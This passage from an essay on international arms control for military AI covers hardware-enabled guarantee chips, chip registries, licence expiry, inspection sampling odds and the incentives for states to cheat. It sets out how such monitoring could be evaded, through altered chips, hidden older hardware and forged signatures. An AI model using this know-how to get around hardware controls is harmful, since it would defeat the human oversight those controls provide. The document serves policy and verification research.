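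Governments have already helped create some of the separation that the cartel would require. Companies need government clearances and classified networks to do secret work, and a model on such a network is cut off from civilian users. But foreign inspectors can't see those networks, so the separation doesn't reassure a rival. The contracts suggest that companies would follow their governments into a cartel, and that the governments would be harder to persuade.

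The missile treaties of the 1970s had an advantage that limits on AI would lack. Missiles and space rockets came to look different for practical reasons, whereas armed forces have no similar reason to use special AI chips and may be worse off with them if civilian chips improve faster.

Cheating would also be easy, because a system without a military marker could still be put to military use. A navy could take an unmarked model from a shipping company and use it to plan a convoy. Vaynman and Volpe reply that early commitments make later deception harder, as Iran found when it tried to hide nuclear work after accepting inspections. But they concede that the cartel could work only if cheating brought a small, short-lived advantage. If the first country to reach human-level AI could eliminate its rivals, no government would risk joining.

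### Chips that can prove what they did

The most demanding proposal would build the inspector into the hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips with a second processor that checks how the main one is used. It resembles a sealed electricity meter, which records how much power a factory uses but not what the factory makes. The system would work as follows:

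1. Rival countries agree on a design for the second processor, called the guarantee processor, and for a sealed case that disables the device if anyone tampers with it. If they don't trust a joint design, each side can supply its own processor, and the device locks whenever the two disagree.
2. Representatives of both sides watch the factories and test a random sample of finished devices.
3. An international registry records who owns each device and where it is. Inspectors visit some of them at random.
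4. While the main chip works, the guarantee processor records whatever the rules concern, such as how much computing went into training a model or which safety tests the model passed.
5. The guarantee processor compares this record with the rules and produces a short statement that the work complied. It signs the statement with a secret digital key, so that a forged or altered statement would fail a check.
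6. Inspectors check the signature. They learn that the owner kept the rules, without learning the model's size, design or training data.

In a stricter version, the chip would block forbidden work or stop running unless the authorities kept renewing its licence. No country could change the rules alone. Ideally, every country able to make advanced chips would join. Aarne and Petrie note that none of these countries yet has a complete supply chain of its own, so it would be harder for one to leave the agreement and start making unrestricted chips.

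A cheat could try to slip altered chips past the factory checks. If inspectors test one device in every 1,000, they have about a 63 percent chance of catching at least one from a batch of 1,000 altered devices. But Aarne and Petrie warn that stealing a powerful model might take only one altered device. This test would have a 0.1 percent chance of catching it, so the other safeguards would have to stop the theft.

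A country could also claim that some chips had gone missing, or fill a secret data centre with older chips without guarantee processors. Aarne and Petrie propose counting the existing chips, letting the licences of missing ones expire, and relying on intelligence agencies to look for hidden sites. The search would matter most for older chips, because they would have no licence to expire.

The chips' signatures are another possible weak point, because anyone who could forge one could make a false statement look genuine. AI found flaws in widely used cryptography in 2026, so the chips would need newer cryptography and a safe way to replace it if it also failed.

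### One data centre, two customers

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 of these chips. A shipping company uses some to run a scheduling model, and a navy uses others to run a planning model. A treaty forbids any training run larger than 200,000 chip-days without agreed safety tests. A chip-day is one chip working for one day.

In a 30-day month, the 10,000 chips have 300,000 chip-days. Their signed statements show 180,000 used to run finished models, 90,000 used for one training run that began and ended that month, and 30,000 idle. These add up to 300,000, so no time is left for a hidden training run on these chips.

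| Question | What inspectors could learn |
|---|---|
| Did anyone train a model above the limit? | Yes, for every chip in the registry |
| Did a model pass the agreed safety tests? | Yes, if the chips can run the tests automatically |
| Which model belongs to the navy? | Only if the treaty requires a label and the navy uses it honestly |
| Did the navy ask its model to plan an attack? | No, unless the navy opened its records |
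| Did an officer use the shipping model to plan a convoy? | No, because the work could look like ordinary scheduling |
| Is a copy of the navy's model running elsewhere? | Only if the chips prevent models from leaving approved devices |

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a chip could not easily detect whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs. Guarantee processors could go into the drones themselves, but an army might swap them for unrestricted chips when war began.

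Missing chips would also matter much more for using a model than for training one. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 chips disappear. They would need 2,000 days, or more than five years, to complete a training run as large as the limit. But if one copy of the planning model needs eight chips, the missing ones could run 12 copies at once. A hardware agreement could therefore slow the development of more capable models, but it could hardly stop a naval headquarters from using an existing one.

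### What a full agreement would leave unsolved

Aarne and Petrie concede that rapid progress could still be destabilising even if a full agreement prevented every other danger they consider, including loss of control. A country with a small lead could use its AI to build better AI, and its rivals might attack before the gap grew too large.

A limit on computing power would only partly prevent one country from pulling ahead of another, because better methods get more out of the same chips. Suppose two countries start out equally capable and have the same limit, but one doubles what it can do with each chip every year and the other every 18 months. After three years the first has improved eightfold and the second fourfold, so the first is twice as capable even though both have obeyed the treaty.

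Governments could go further and require countries to share their best models. They could also let each bloc switch off much of the other's computing power, a gentler version of deterrence by sabotage. A country could instead promise not to develop anything that would undermine its rivals' nuclear weapons, but inspectors might have to monitor all of its research to check that promise.

Aarne and Petrie still think rivals might keep an agreement, because breaking it would restart a dangerous race. In a simplified version of their model, the existing balance of power is worth 1, winning the race is worth 1.5, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If the first country to cheat has a 75 percent chance of winning, cheating is worth 1.125 (0.75 × 1.5) when there is no risk of catastrophe. A risk above about 11 percent lowers that value below 1, so the country does better by keeping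 the agreement.

The result depends heavily on what leaders believe. If they valued winning at 2, they would cheat unless they put the risk of catastrophe above 33 percent. Neither government has yet publicly endorsed even the Brookings proposals. The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) reports that both are wary of anything that might slow their own technology.

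### Research that could make checks possible

Nuclear inspectors have often had something physical to measure. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, though the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI model would escalate a crisis.

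Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to help develop a way to verify limits on military AI. Governments would first have to agree which parts of a military system inspectors may see, such as its code, training data or activity logs. Researchers would build tamper-resistant tools to monitor the system's use of computing power. They would also test whether computing power predicts danger better in military systems than in AI generally. If it does, governments could limit military computing without restricting civilian work. But inspectors would still have to distinguish military from civilian computing, and they could not do that from a data centre's chips.

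As part of their agenda, Fujimoto and Benz also propose research on cooperation between adversaries, including simulated negotiations, and on how to detect when people are losing real influence over a military system.

The work on human influence could give "meaningful human control" a measurable definition. Researchers might plant errors in an AI's plans and measure what share of them officers catch. If officers caught 90 percent of the errors when given an hour but only 20 percent when given ten minutes, two governments could agree on a minimum time for review. Checking that officers took that time in a real crisis would still be difficult.

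Fujimoto and Benz accept that it may be too early for arms control on AI and see confidence-building measures as a way to begin.

| Proposal | What it limits | How others could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline and regular talks | Nothing | Test calls, and each side's own intelligence | A government may lie or fail to answer |
| Shared definition of human control | Nothing by itself | Comparison of published policies | Experts have not yet agreed on the terms |
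| Ban on AI deciding nuclear use | The final decision to launch | Hardly at all; it relies on self-interest | AI can still shape the advice behind the decision |
| Ban on AI starting cyberattacks on nuclear command | Attacks that no person ordered | Investigation after an attack | The victim may be unable to tell whether a person gave the order |
| AI cartel | The form that military AI takes | Markers, special hardware and audits | An unmarked civilian model can do military work |
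| Limits on computing power | The size of training runs, or the total number of chips | Chip registry and inspections of data centres | Better methods get more from the same chips |
| Hardware-enabled guarantees | Whatever the chips can measure, mainly training | Signed statements, sealed devices and random inspections | The chips cannot tell what people do with a model's answers |
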